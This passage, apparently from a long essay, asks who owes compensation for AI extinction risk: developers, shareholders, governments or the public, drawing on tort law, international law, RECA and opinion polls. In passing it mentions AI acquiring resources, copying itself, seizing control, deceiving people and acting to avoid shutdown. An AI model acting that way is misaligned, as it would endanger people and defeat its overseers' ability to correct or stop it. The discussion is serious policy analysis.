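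Hurd means this as a reason to reject the theory. A state that followed it would have to compare every risk that neighbours impose on one another, weighing one family's pit bull against the other's tractor, pond and boomerang. She also doubts that anyone can say which risks are of the same kind, since a pouncing ocelot and a safe hanging over the pavement are both "risks from above". These problems are serious for a general system of charges but matter much less for AI, because a few companies impose the risk and no sensible way of sorting risks puts the girl's dog in the same class as extinction. Hurd's remaining objection is that someone who never learns of a danger and isn't harmed by it has suffered no wrong. This is close to Rowe's argument about pure risks, and it applies to AI as much as to anything else.

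She also argues that if her opponents are right about what makes imposing risk wrong, and the debt is really a duty to return an unfair gain, then neither ignorance nor compulsion would excuse the developers. Someone who takes your umbrella by honest mistake, for example, must still give it back. The duty would be limited to the gain, though, as in Caney's compromise. A founder would owe what he made from the risky work, which could be billions of dollars but still far less than the value of the risk.

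Not everyone thinks that reciprocity matters in itself. In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2024) argues that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. The first also counts against the developers, since they can stop and the girl cannot escape the risk. The second depends on what happens later, because her claim against them weakens if AI makes her rich and healthy.

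### The developers' defences

The companies can say that their work brings large benefits that nobody pays them for. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept about 2% of the value their innovations created. Suppose AI is worth $1,000 trillion to the world, its developers keep 2% of that, and the risk costs $820 trillion. The project is worthwhile on balance, but a company that had to pay for the whole risk out of $20 trillion would abandon it. Bostrom and colleagues saw this danger in charging inventors for harms without crediting them for benefits.

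This is a good objection to a badly designed price on risk, but a government could answer it by paying developers for the benefits and charging them separately for the risk. The objection has less force against a duty of repair, because the benefits and the risk may fall on different people. Suppose AI brings the average person a benefit worth $300,000 and exposes each person to a risk that warrants $100,000 in compensation. A villager who gets a benefit worth $1,000 is still $99,000 short, however much AI benefits people in California.

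Fletcher discusses a 1910 case that supports her view. During a two-day storm, a ship's captain kept his vessel tied to another man's dock. The court agreed that putting to sea would have been foolhardy, but it still made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage to the dock. Under a rival view, which Fletcher calls the paradigm of reasonableness, a victim has no claim if the risk does more good than harm overall. A company that relies on this view has to show that the good outweighs the harm, which nobody can yet do for a system with a serious chance of killing everyone.

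Some developers say they are making AI safer than their rivals would. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company has argued that it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones. If a careful laboratory lowers the total risk, exposed people have better prospects with it than without it, so by McCarthy's test the laboratory owes them nothing. This defence could succeed, but the company has to show that its safety work reduces the danger by more than its money, talent and competition add to it. Nobody has measured either effect. The argument also depends on what rivals would have done, so it is partly about how to divide a debt among several firms.

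Competition does not amount to compulsion either. In Fletcher's example, a driver jumped from his moving cab into a busy street because a gunman was threatening him. Fletcher excuses him because the emergency was sudden and he could not fairly have been expected to stay in the cab. AI developers, like blasters and crop dusters, chose to enter their industry and mostly knew what people said about it. If Irving is right that the companies could stop on their own, they cannot use this excuse at all.

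The legality of building advanced AI does not exempt developers from paying compensation. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s, a landowner lawfully built a reservoir. The water broke into an old shaft and flooded his neighbour's coal mine, and he had to pay although he had not personally been careless. Blasting and crop dusting are also legal, and those who do them pay for the damage. Nor can an AI company invoke the strict sense of the polluter-pays principle and say that it has met the official standard. That defence works only where the authorities have decided how much pollution is acceptable, and no government has set a permitted level of extinction risk.

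The last defence is that nobody knows the probability. That is true, and it makes the amount owed very uncertain, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. Someone who thinks the extinction risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should act as if it were the average, 5.05%. At $10 million per life, that risk is worth about $505,000 a person. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, "lack of full scientific certainty" is similarly no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. But that principle concerns precautions, and it doesn't remove a claimant's normal burden of proving her loss in court.

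Setting each company's charge according to its own leader's estimate of the risk would be a mistake. A leader who gives a 25% chance of disaster could hardly object to the use of that figure, but the rule would reward companies whose leaders deny the danger or refuse to discuss it, and the others would soon learn to do the same.

### How far the debt reaches into the shareholders' pockets

Investors have a legal protection that most others who impose risks lack. Under limited liability, a shareholder can lose no more than she paid for her shares. Suppose a company with $100 million of assets does $1 billion of damage. Its shares become worthless, the victims share the $100 million, and nobody pays them the other $900 million. The shareholders may have drawn large dividends for years beforehand, and they keep those.

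Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued in 1991 that the law should end limited liability for corporate torts. A bank that lends to a risky company can charge more interest or ask for a guarantee, but someone who lives next to the company's factory never had a chance to bargain. Limited liability therefore draws too much money into dangerous industries, because investors keep the profits and leave part of the losses to strangers. Hansmann and Kraakman would make each shareholder liable, in proportion to her holding, for damages the company couldn't pay. If those came to $900 million, someone with 1% of the shares would pay $9 million and someone with a millionth would pay $900. Because no shareholder would have to cover another's portion, ordinary people could keep buying and selling shares without checking who else owned them. Joseph Grundfest replied in 1992 that the shares would move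 to owners the courts could not reach.

For AI, the sums are so large that even proportional liability would ruin small savers. If a company worth $1 trillion owed the whole $820 trillion, a person with $1,000 of its shares would own a billionth of it and owe about $820,000. Investors who expected this would sell, and the company would have trouble raising money. Hansmann and Kraakman could say that the rule should have this effect on an industry that costs more than it is worth. But their rule covers damage that has already happened, so shareholders would owe nothing under it for a risk of extinction unless the law also recognised a debt for exposure to that risk.

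It would also treat very different investors alike. A technology company that invests billions of dollars, or a venture capital firm with a board seat, can ask what precautions the developer takes and refuse to fund the next model until it takes better ones. A teacher whose pension fund tracks the stock market owns a tiny share of the same company but has no such power. The fund manager usually votes for her. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, cites an estimate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. He compares this with representative democracy, in which citizens also leave decisions to others.

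If the polluter is whoever controls the dangerous activity, the large backer counts as a polluter but the teacher doesn't. She might still owe compensation under the beneficiary-pays principle, but only up to what she has gained from her shares, say $500. The backer shares responsibility for the risk itself, so his debt could exceed his profit. Fund managers fall somewhere in between. They don't receive most of the profits, but they control the votes and could have used them to demand more caution.

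### When exposed people own the company

If investors owe compensation, some people would both owe it and be owed it. A large part of humanity would be in this position under the open global investment model described in Bostrom's paper. In this model, one or more companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, under rules set by a host government. Investors from all over the world can buy shares, including pension funds and governments, and charities could hold shares for people too poor to invest. The host government promises not to seize the companies or impose confiscatory taxes. Bostrom argues that this would spread the gains more widely than a national project, give rival countries a reason to cooperate and rely on laws that already work.

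Whether it would settle the debt for extinction risk depends on how the girl gets her shares. If her family buys them at the market price, they have made an investment that any saver with a brokerage account can already make, and the company has compensated nobody. If the company instead gave a free share to every exposed person, its existing owners would give up part of the gains, and the gift could count as advance payment for the risk.

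Suppose instead that people already own shares in the company and it also pays them compensation. Let n be the number of exposed people, D the amount the company owes each of them, and s the fraction of the company that a given person owns. She receives D but, as an owner, bears a fraction s of the total bill, nD, so her net gain is D(1 − sn). If everyone owns an equal share, s is 1/n and the net gain is zero, because each person is paying herself. If shares are unequal, money passes from those who own more than the average to those who own less. For example, in a world of ten people, suppose one owns 91% of the company, the others own 1% each, and the company owes everyone $100. The large owner pays $910 and receives $100, while each of the others pays $10 and receives $100.

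Real ownership is closer to the second case. Bostrom estimates that the Gini coefficient of global share ownership is about 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and a value close to 1 means one person owns everything. He points out that a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. That supports his model over nationalisation, but most of humanity would still own little or nothing, so most of the debt would remain.

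A company with many shareholders could also argue that they accepted the risk, and some of them probably did. But a person who buys shares in an AI company faces the same chance of extinction as her neighbour who doesn't, and she may buy them only to have something if her job disappears. Taking this reasonable precaution against a danger that others created does not mean that she, or her children, agreed to the danger.

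Owning a share also doesn't necessarily bring any control. Bostrom's illustration has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If the public holds a million of a company's one-vote shares and the founders hold 10,000 of its 1,000-vote shares, the founders own about 1% of the company and have about 91% of the votes. If the debt is divided by ownership, the public pays about 99% of it for decisions that the founders made. Anyone who wants the people who imposed the risk to pay would have to divide the debt by votes, or let the founders owe more than their shares are worth.

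The model's protection of investors causes another difficulty. Bostrom wants governments to protect the company's property so that people everywhere will trust it with their money. Even a justified charge of hundreds of trillions of dollars, if it came later, would look to those investors like the seizure they had been told would never happen. The company's charter would have to include the claim of the people exposed to the risk before outsiders invested, so that investors knew what they were buying. The claim could take the form of a free class of shares for everyone alive. These shares would come out of what the founders and investors would otherwise have owned, so no later generation would have to fund them. But this works only for resources that the company had a right to own, and it isn't obvious that building the first AGI gives anyone a right to the stars.

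## The view that governments owe it

Governments write the laws that AI companies work under, approve their data centres, and give some of them contracts. Governments can also stop every developer in their territory at once, which no company can do. The US government used a small part of that power when it cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. If developers owe something for the risk, the governments that helped them and could have stopped them probably do too. People owed compensation also have a practical reason to prefer claiming it from governments, which can raise taxes and rarely cease to exist.

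### What governments did and declined to do

Governments knew about the danger. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union recognised that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee listed the risk that AI would acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from humans.

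In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. His replacement order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". That July the White House published a plan, *Winning the Race*, which included proposals for research on controlling AI and official tests for national security risks. The same month, Trump offered data centre builders federal land, faster permits and possible loans, and the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

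China also put public money into AI, through a state-backed fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) that started in January 2025. That August, the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. In the same week, it said it would drop a proposed law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. However, since August 2025 EU law has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

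Governments also discouraged one another from slowing down. At a Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a statement that about 60 countries, including China, supported. The statement contained little about extinction, so their refusal probably did little to reduce safety. In September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, went further when he told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

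A government racing to build AI can argue that its rivals would build the same systems anyway. That argument justifies refusing to stop alone much better than it justifies refusing to negotiate, and governments, unlike companies, can make treaties with their rivals. Suppose the extinction risk is 5% if the United States and China both race, 4% if one of them stops alone, and 1% if both slow down together. A government that refuses to stop alone adds only one percentage point to the risk, while one that rejects an achievable agreement to slow down together adds four.

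### Causing a risk, permitting it and failing to prevent it

A state that builds a dangerous system, or pays a company to build it, causes the risk. Like a private developer, it breaches the duty not to endanger other people without a good enough reason.

Permitting a risk is different from creating one. People don't blame a licensing office for every crash by a driver who passed the test, but they would blame it for giving out licences without testing anyone. Similarly, a government has a duty to find out how dangerous an activity is before allowing it, and to set conditions. In most countries, developers don't need a permit to train a large AI model. Officials approve the data centre, based on matters such as its noise, water use and power use.

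A state that does nothing about a danger created by private parties fails to prevent it. Its duty is to take reasonable care, which depends on what it knew and could have done. The US government could do a great deal because most of the leading developers are in its territory. Azerbaijan's government has also failed to prevent the risk, but it could hardly have prevented it.

These distinctions affect how much a government owes. If reasonable regulation would have cut the extinction risk from 5% to 3%, a state that merely failed to regulate is responsible for two percentage points. The developers are responsible for all five, as is a state that commissioned the system.

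### The duty of prevention in international law

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out international law's rules on lawful activities that might harm people abroad in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). The articles cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm, so a 1% chance of extinction would qualify. The state where the activity takes place must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or minimise the risk. It must require a permit, assess the danger before granting one, and step in if the operator breaks the conditions. Whether an activity is risky depends on what a properly informed observer would have recognised, so a government cannot escape these duties by choosing advisers who dismiss the danger.

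The duty is one of due diligence: a state must make serious efforts to prevent harm but need not succeed. The International Law Commission expects more care where the danger is greater and where the state is richer and better organised. It cites the case of the *Alabama*, a warship built in a British shipyard for the Confederacy during the American Civil War, which Britain allowed to sail. In the 1872 arbitration, Britain argued that it had owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to amend its laws if they were too weak. The United States won $15.5 million in that case, so it would be awkward for it to argue now that no American statute lets it restrain AI developers. In a more recent case, after pollution from the firm Sandoz reached the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it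 had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

The articles may not cover AI. They apply only to harm that comes from an activity's "physical consequences", because the Commission wanted to leave out damage from monetary and social policy. In its commentary's example of a weapons stockpile, the risk of an accidental explosion counts, but the risk that somebody fires the weapons in a war doesn't, because firing them doesn't follow from storing them. An AI system that turned against its makers would be more like the accident, since nobody would have chosen to use it that way, whereas a terrorist's use of AI to design a virus would be more like firing the weapons. A government lawyer could still argue that training a model isn't the kind of physical activity the Commission had in mind. The articles are also only a draft, and governments had concluded no treaty based on them by July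 2015, according to the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015).

The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave the duty more authority in its 23 July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that customary law, which binds states even without a treaty, requires them to prevent significant harm to the environment, including global harm that builds up from many sources. A state may breach the duty by licensing fossil fuel exploration, subsidising fossil fuels or failing to limit companies' emissions. A state that fails to regulate a company is responsible for that failure, so a claimant need not show that the company was acting for the state. An injured state may bring a claim against any of the states at fault.

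Much of this reasoning would apply to governments that fund, permit and fail to regulate dangerous AI. But the duty the judges described protects the environment, and they set a strict standard of care partly because science had "indisputably established" the risk. The risk of extinction from AI is not indisputably established, because researchers disagree widely about it.

The opinion does less to help the girl in Azerbaijan get compensation. A state is responsible as soon as it breaches an obligation, even if no harm follows. It must then stop the breach, and it may have to promise not to repeat it. Where the obligation protects a common interest such as the climate, any state can demand this. But compensation requires damage and a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the damage. So if the duty extends to AI, Azerbaijan could demand today that the United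 States take more care, but it could not claim compensation until people were hurt. The judges also declined to treat the polluter-pays principle as law between states. The opinion isn't legally binding, though UNRIC's *Climate*, a UN information page, predicts that courts will rely on it. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's compulsory jurisdiction.

The International Law Commission dealt with payment separately in its *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006). Under these principles, the operator of the dangerous activity is primarily liable, without proof of fault. Principle 4 says that the operator should carry insurance or similar security, and that if this isn't enough, the state where the activity took place should make sure that more money is available. The operator's liability doesn't release the state from its own duty of prevention. These principles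 are not binding either, and they too provide for compensation only to people who have suffered damage.

### A satellite over Canada

The International Law Commission found that outer space is the only area in which governments have generally accepted that the state itself must pay for damage even if it did nothing wrong. Under the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), usually called the Space Liability Convention, a "launching state" is absolutely liable for damage that its space object does on the ground or to aircraft in flight. Absolute liability is strict liability with hardly any defences. Launching states include any state that launches the object or procures the launch, and any state whose territory or facility the launcher uses. If a private company's rocket takes off from New Zealand and falls on a house in Chile, New Zealand must pay,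 even if its government neither owned the rocket nor made any mistake.

A similar rule for AI would make a state liable for any system that a company trained in its territory. The state would be liable even if it had taken reasonable care, and even if it had only permitted the risk rather than caused it. Governments would also have a strong reason to inspect the systems trained there. States that jointly launch a space object are each liable for all the damage it causes, so a country that provided land and electricity to a foreign AI developer could owe the full compensation.

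The best-known test came on 24 January 1978, when Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, broke up over northern Canada. Canadian and American teams searched for radioactive debris until October and recovered about 0.1% of the power source, according to *COSMOS 954*, a Canadian government account. The search cost more than $13.5 million, according to UPI (1981). Canada claimed only about C$6 million, because it left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million "in full and final settlement", according to the agreement reprinted in UNOOSA's *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities*. *After the Fall*, an article on the Canadian claim, notes that the Soviet Union did not expressly accept legal liability.

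The convention helped Canada recover less than a quarter of what the search had cost, more than three years after the accident. It was also an easy case, because the satellite belonged to the Soviet state, so the settlement didn't test whether a government would pay for a private company's mistake. Most interesting for exposed persons, Canada was claiming the cost of finding the debris, which had fallen on an almost empty region, before it hurt anyone. But that money was still for dealing with a danger, and no resident of the Northwest Territories received a payment for having lived near it.

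### Living downwind of the bomb

The US government has paid individuals for a danger it created. It tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico in 1945 and later carried out 100 above-ground explosions at its Nevada test site. Recent modelling shows that the fallout spread across much of North America, according to the Arms Control Association's *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*. In 1984 a federal judge found that the government had been negligent towards several people downwind who developed cancer. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1987 because American law protects the government's policy choices from such suits. Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) in 1990.

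The U.S. Department of Justice, which runs the compensation programme, calls the payments "partial restitution" for people who developed certain serious illnesses after exposure to radiation from the nuclear weapons programme, or for their survivors. According to Los Alamos County's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act Information*, a claimant needs a diagnosis of a listed disease and must have lived or worked in a designated place for a set period. She does not have to prove that radiation made her ill. According to the Office of Rep. Moylan's *RECA FAQs*, the programme pays $100,000 to people who lived downwind, people present at the tests and uranium workers. People with illnesses linked to waste from the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, receive $50,000 or their documented medical expenses, whichever is greater.

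Suppose that 20 of every 100 people in a town would have developed a listed cancer anyway, and fallout raised the number to 21. A court that required each patient to prove that fallout caused her cancer would probably reject all 21 claims, because each patient would most likely have become ill without it. RECA pays all 21 and pays nothing to the other 79, who were exposed to the same fallout but stayed well. In this respect it resembles McCarthy's Natural Lottery rule. RECA is a good precedent for a state that admits it endangered people and pays those who fall ill without disputing the cause, but a poor one for paying people who were endangered but not harmed.

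The programme's history suggests how a larger one might fare. Congress let it lapse, and the Justice Department accepted no claims after 10 June 2024, Silversmith reported. Congress revived it in July 2025 as part of a large spending bill, partly because of Senator Josh Hawley's influence. It will again stop taking new claims on 31 December 2027, according to Tuba City Regional Health Care's *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program*. The Office of Rep. Moylan (2026), in its summary of a bill to widen the programme, objects that the programme still excludes exposed communities. Unlike the girl in Azerbaijan, the people downwind were mostly American voters represented in Congress, and even they waited almost three decades after the last above-ground tests for the programme to begin.

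### Taxpayers who pay themselves

Taxpayers fund any compensation a government pays. This hardly matters for RECA. The Congressional Budget Office put the possible cost of the revived programme at $7.7 billion, the Arms Control Association reported, which is about $23 for each American, so someone who receives $100,000 gets far more than they contribute. But a risk of extinction endangers the taxpayers too. If every government owed each of its citizens $100,000 and taxed them equally to pay for it, the citizens would be paying themselves, as equal shareholders in an AI company would if the company compensated them.

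If only some governments owe compensation, their taxpayers would have to pay people in other countries. Suppose the US government had to compensate everyone alive for a 1% risk of extinction, using American values for a statistical life. The bill would be $820 trillion, or about $2.4 million for each American. Each American would receive $100,000 in compensation, and so would lose about $2.3 million on average, even though their government had put them at risk too. The Space Liability Convention doesn't cover a launching state's own nationals. Under a similar AI treaty, Americans would still have to pay for everyone else's compensation but would no longer receive the $100,000 themselves.

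One reply is that the nurse helped to choose the government, though that depends on whether voters authorise what their governments do. Another is that the government should collect the money from the developers first, which fits the Commission's view that the operator is primarily liable. That is fairer to her, but all the developers together are worth a small fraction of $820 trillion.

Living taxpayers could not pay it either. The US government raises about $5 trillion a year. Even if it spent that money on nothing else, it would need about 160 years to pay the compensation, without interest. AI might enlarge the economy enough to make the debt manageable, but most of the people earning in that economy would be born later, so they would be paying for a risk they had no part in imposing.

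### Debts that outlive the debtors

One objection is that if a government owes compensation, today's children will eventually pay, through their taxes, for a risk that other people imposed. The usual reply is that a state, like a company, keeps its obligations when its members change. A treaty, for example, still binds a state after the people who signed it die. On this view, the children share the obligation because they belong to the state that imposed the risk.

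A state can take generations to pay for compensation, as Britain did. In 1833 Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire and voted £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, to compensate the slave owners. The people they had enslaved received nothing. The government borrowed £15 million of this in 1835, later absorbed the loan into other government stock, and finished paying off that stock in 2015. Taxpayers born 150 years after abolition, including descendants of enslaved people, helped pay it off.

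The loan shows that a state can carry a debt for 180 years, which matters if the debt for AI is enormous, but it is no evidence that the last people to pay justly owed it. The slave owners had received their money in the 1830s, and by 2015 the creditors were investors who held government bonds. A government could likewise borrow from a bank to pay the girl at once, and later taxpayers would repay the bank. They would have a reason to pay, since a state that defaults will struggle to borrow again, but that reason has nothing to do with who endangered her.

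Haiti's experience is a reason not to rely on persistence alone. In 1825 France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs for the property, including enslaved people, that French colonists had lost in the Haitian revolution. Haitians were paying off loans connected with that demand until 1947. If later citizens owe whatever their state once agreed to pay, then later Haitians owed this money, which few people now believe.

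Thomas Jefferson rejected inherited debts in general. He wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not burden it for the next, and he calculated that no public debt should last longer than about 19 years. The philosopher Janna Thompson argued in 2002 that citizens expect their successors to keep the commitments they make, so they must keep their predecessors' commitments and repair their predecessors' wrongs. Germany's support for Holocaust survivors is a good example for her side. Most of the Germans whose taxes fund it today were born after 1945, and hardly anyone thinks the payments unjust.

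The German payments seem fair because today's Germans inherited the state's assets as well as its guilt, and because the survivors are still alive. An American born in 2100 would also inherit courts, roads and perhaps an economy that AI had made very rich. She could fairly accept some of the state's old debts with them, as the driver's heir would. But an heir can refuse an estate worth less than its debts, while a citizen can only emigrate, so a fair rule would limit her share of the debt to the value of what the state passed on to her.

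This argument gets weaker the further away the payers are. It applies only to citizens of the states that imposed the risk, and few states have lasted even 500 years. A person living near another star in 10,000 years would probably have ancestors from most countries on Earth and no tie to the US government. The United States also could not itself offer that star as payment, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space.

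### Countries with no part in building AI

About 6.4 billion people live outside the United States and China. If those two governments owed each of them $100,000, the total would be $640 trillion, or about 13 years of the two countries' combined output. Some of these people live in countries that contribute to the risk. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and several Gulf states host large data centres. Azerbaijan does nothing comparable, so its people would not pay for their own compensation through taxes, and their government did not choose to take the risk.

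International law more readily gives people abroad a say in how a risk is managed than compensation for bearing it. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles give states that an activity is likely to affect a right to help design the arrangements for managing the risk, but not a veto. Its 2006 principles would also give foreign victims access to remedies at least as good as those available to victims at home. That protects foreigners from discrimination, but after the *Buckley* ruling an American who has been exposed to a danger and remains healthy can expect little from a court, and equal treatment would entitle a foreigner in the same position to the same.

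Azerbaijan's government would probably have to make the girl's claim for her. Under the Space Liability Convention, states present claims to other states through diplomatic channels, and the Canadian government received the Soviet Union's C$3 million. Azerbaijan's government could settle the claims of ten million people in exchange for a pipeline contract or a discount on AI services. If it agreed to a full and final settlement, as Canada did, the girl would have no further claim between states, even if none of the benefit had reached her village.

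## The view that the public shares the responsibility

An AI company might argue that many citizens have given up any claim to compensation because they buy AI products, vote for politicians who let AI development continue and hope for the cures it may bring. On this view, these citizens agreed to the risk, and those who helped to create it may even owe part of the compensation.

A person can lose a claim to compensation without owing compensation to anyone else. If you accept a lift from a drunk friend and he crashes, you may lose your claim against him. But you owe nothing to a pedestrian he hits unless you also bought the drinks or handed him the keys, and you can't give up the pedestrian's claim on her behalf.

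Consent normally counts only if a person knows what she is agreeing to, has a real alternative and can refuse. Five people help test whether the public has consented to the risk from AI: a translator in Madrid who pays for a chatbot, a retired teacher who votes in Ohio, a shopkeeper in Chengdu whose government funds AI and whom he cannot vote out, a girl in Azerbaijan, and an Amish farmer named Jeb. Jeb comes from an example by the philosopher Rahul Kumar, which Endörfer (2025) uses in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. He lives under a flight path, gets nothing from air travel and loses an arm when a piece of an aeroplane falls on him. He has presumably never used AI either.

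### Asking eight billion people

If people have a right not to be endangered by others, it seems that anyone who wants to endanger them must ask first. Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that this quickly demands too much. He thought of rights as a boundary around each person that others may not cross without permission. Breaking someone's leg crosses that boundary, but it is unclear whether imposing a one-in-a-million risk of a broken leg does. If it does, nobody may drive without asking everyone along the road. Otherwise, there must be some probability below which permission is not needed, and the idea of a natural right does not determine what that probability is. In 1983 Peter Railton similarly argued that because every chimney sends particles across other people's boundaries, a strict right against such pollution would shut down most industry.

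McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, keeps the right not to be exposed to risk but denies that it is absolute. Someone may impose a risk if the exposed person consents, or if the good he does sufficiently outweighs the burden on her. Since the burden is the expected harm, very little good is enough to justify a Sunday drive. Exposing someone to strong radiation in an experiment, however, requires her consent.

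Even when the good is large enough, McCarthy thinks one should normally ask first, unless asking would be "unduly onerous". If you are away on holiday and I need some of your medicine to save my life, I may take it without asking, but I still owe you for it. An AI company could likewise say that it can't ask eight billion people, but this would excuse it only from asking, not from compensating them. The excuse also requires that the project's benefits clearly outweigh the danger, and McCarthy takes small risks to large numbers of people seriously. He thinks it would be wrong for a man to save money by pouring a chemical into a river if this gave a million people a one-in-a-million risk of death each. A 1% extinction risk is 10,000 times greater for each person and falls on about 8,000 times as many people.

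Nozick also explained why having to ask permission can raise the price. Suppose a pipeline company would gain $1 million by crossing a farmer's field and would do $1,000 of damage. If the company needs his permission, he might hold out for $300,000. If it may dig without permission and pay for the damage later, he gets $1,000 and the company keeps the rest of the gain. AI companies never bargained with the girl, so a payment that only restores her prospects may be less than she could have obtained by bargaining.

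### The willing person

English lawyers call the defence of consent *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that a willing person suffers no legal wrong. Courts apply it narrowly. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a man was drilling rock for a railway contractor while a crane swung stones over his head, and one fell on him. He had known about the danger and carried on working, but the House of Lords held that this did not prove he had agreed to bear the risk of his employers' negligence.

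The translator has a better case than Smith, who could have escaped the stones by leaving his job. She faces the same extinction risk whether or not she cancels her subscription. She bought today's chatbot, while most of the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet. The company also can't assume that she understands the danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that just under half of American adults could correctly judge AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down.

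The teacher, the shopkeeper and Jeb have not even bought anything. Parents can consent to an operation on their daughter because it is meant to help her, but no AI company has asked the girl's parents. A truck driver in Minnesota described having no power to refuse in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026): "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

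Some people want the companies to race to build superintelligence. John Locke imagined a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in with a friend he has longed to see. He can't leave, but he stays willingly. An engineer who knows the odds of extinction and wants superintelligence as soon as possible is in a similar position. He could not have stopped the race, so by the strict legal test he did not consent to the risk, but it would be odd for him to demand payment for something he had urged on everyone. Willingness like his therefore weakens the claims of a few informed enthusiasts, but other people are still owed compensation.

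### What people say they want

Surveys give the best evidence of how many enthusiasts there are. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", defined as systems that far exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. Some 64% said that nobody should build it without first confirming that it is safe and controllable, including 30% who would never allow it. Only 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and the institute reports that 5% chose "as quickly as possible".

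Other pollsters have asked whether AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% of American adults said too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, while 16% weren't sure. In an Associated Press–NORC poll published that October, 64% said too quickly, 27% about right and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times. Both polls found a clear majority who think AI is moving too fast, but it is hard to tell whether opinion changed between them because the February poll offered "not sure" as an answer.

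Support for actually stopping depends heavily on the question:

- In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked 1,007 likely voters whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they have proved that people can control it. It was an agree-or-disagree question, and 82% agreed.
- That September more than 1,300 likely voters heard about a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it.
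- The same month, 2,064 American adults had to choose between pausing AI to reduce the risks and continuing for the benefits. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 48% chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know.
- Also in September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options, including a slowdown. Only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

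People tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, so the 82% is probably too high as a measure of firm opposition. For example, in the Future of Life Institute's results, 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, but even more of them supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. On the other side, a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% of Americans rejected the idea that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 35.6% said that it would be irresponsible not to create it.

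The polls refute a company's claim that the public has accepted the risk, but they can't show what any particular person agreed to. Suppose 31 of 100 passengers want the pilot to fly through a storm to save an hour. He can't treat the other 69 as willing. If the numbers were reversed, he might have good reasons to follow the majority, but he still couldn't say that the other 31 had agreed.

Even people who supported taking the risk may not have given up a claim to compensation. Someone can support a new runway and still expect payment if it makes their house unlivable. No pollster asked people whether they would accept a given chance of extinction without compensation.

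The surveys also leave out most of the people at risk. Pollsters asked people in the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain whether to pause or continue AI development. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8% across the six countries, and support for continuing ranged from 30.6% to 39.8%, according to IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian press report. Those countries have about 8% of the world's population. The surveys interviewed adults, so they also don't measure what the world's two billion or more children want.

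### Customers

Tacit consent is consent that people give by their behaviour. John Locke argued that anyone who uses a government's territory, even by travelling on its roads, tacitly agrees to obey it. David Hume replied in 1748 that one might as well say a man who was carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he would drown if he left. A. John Simmons later set out conditions under which silence counts as consent. If the chair of a meeting proposes moving it to Tuesday and asks for objections, those who say nothing have agreed, because they know what silence means, have time to speak and lose little by objecting.

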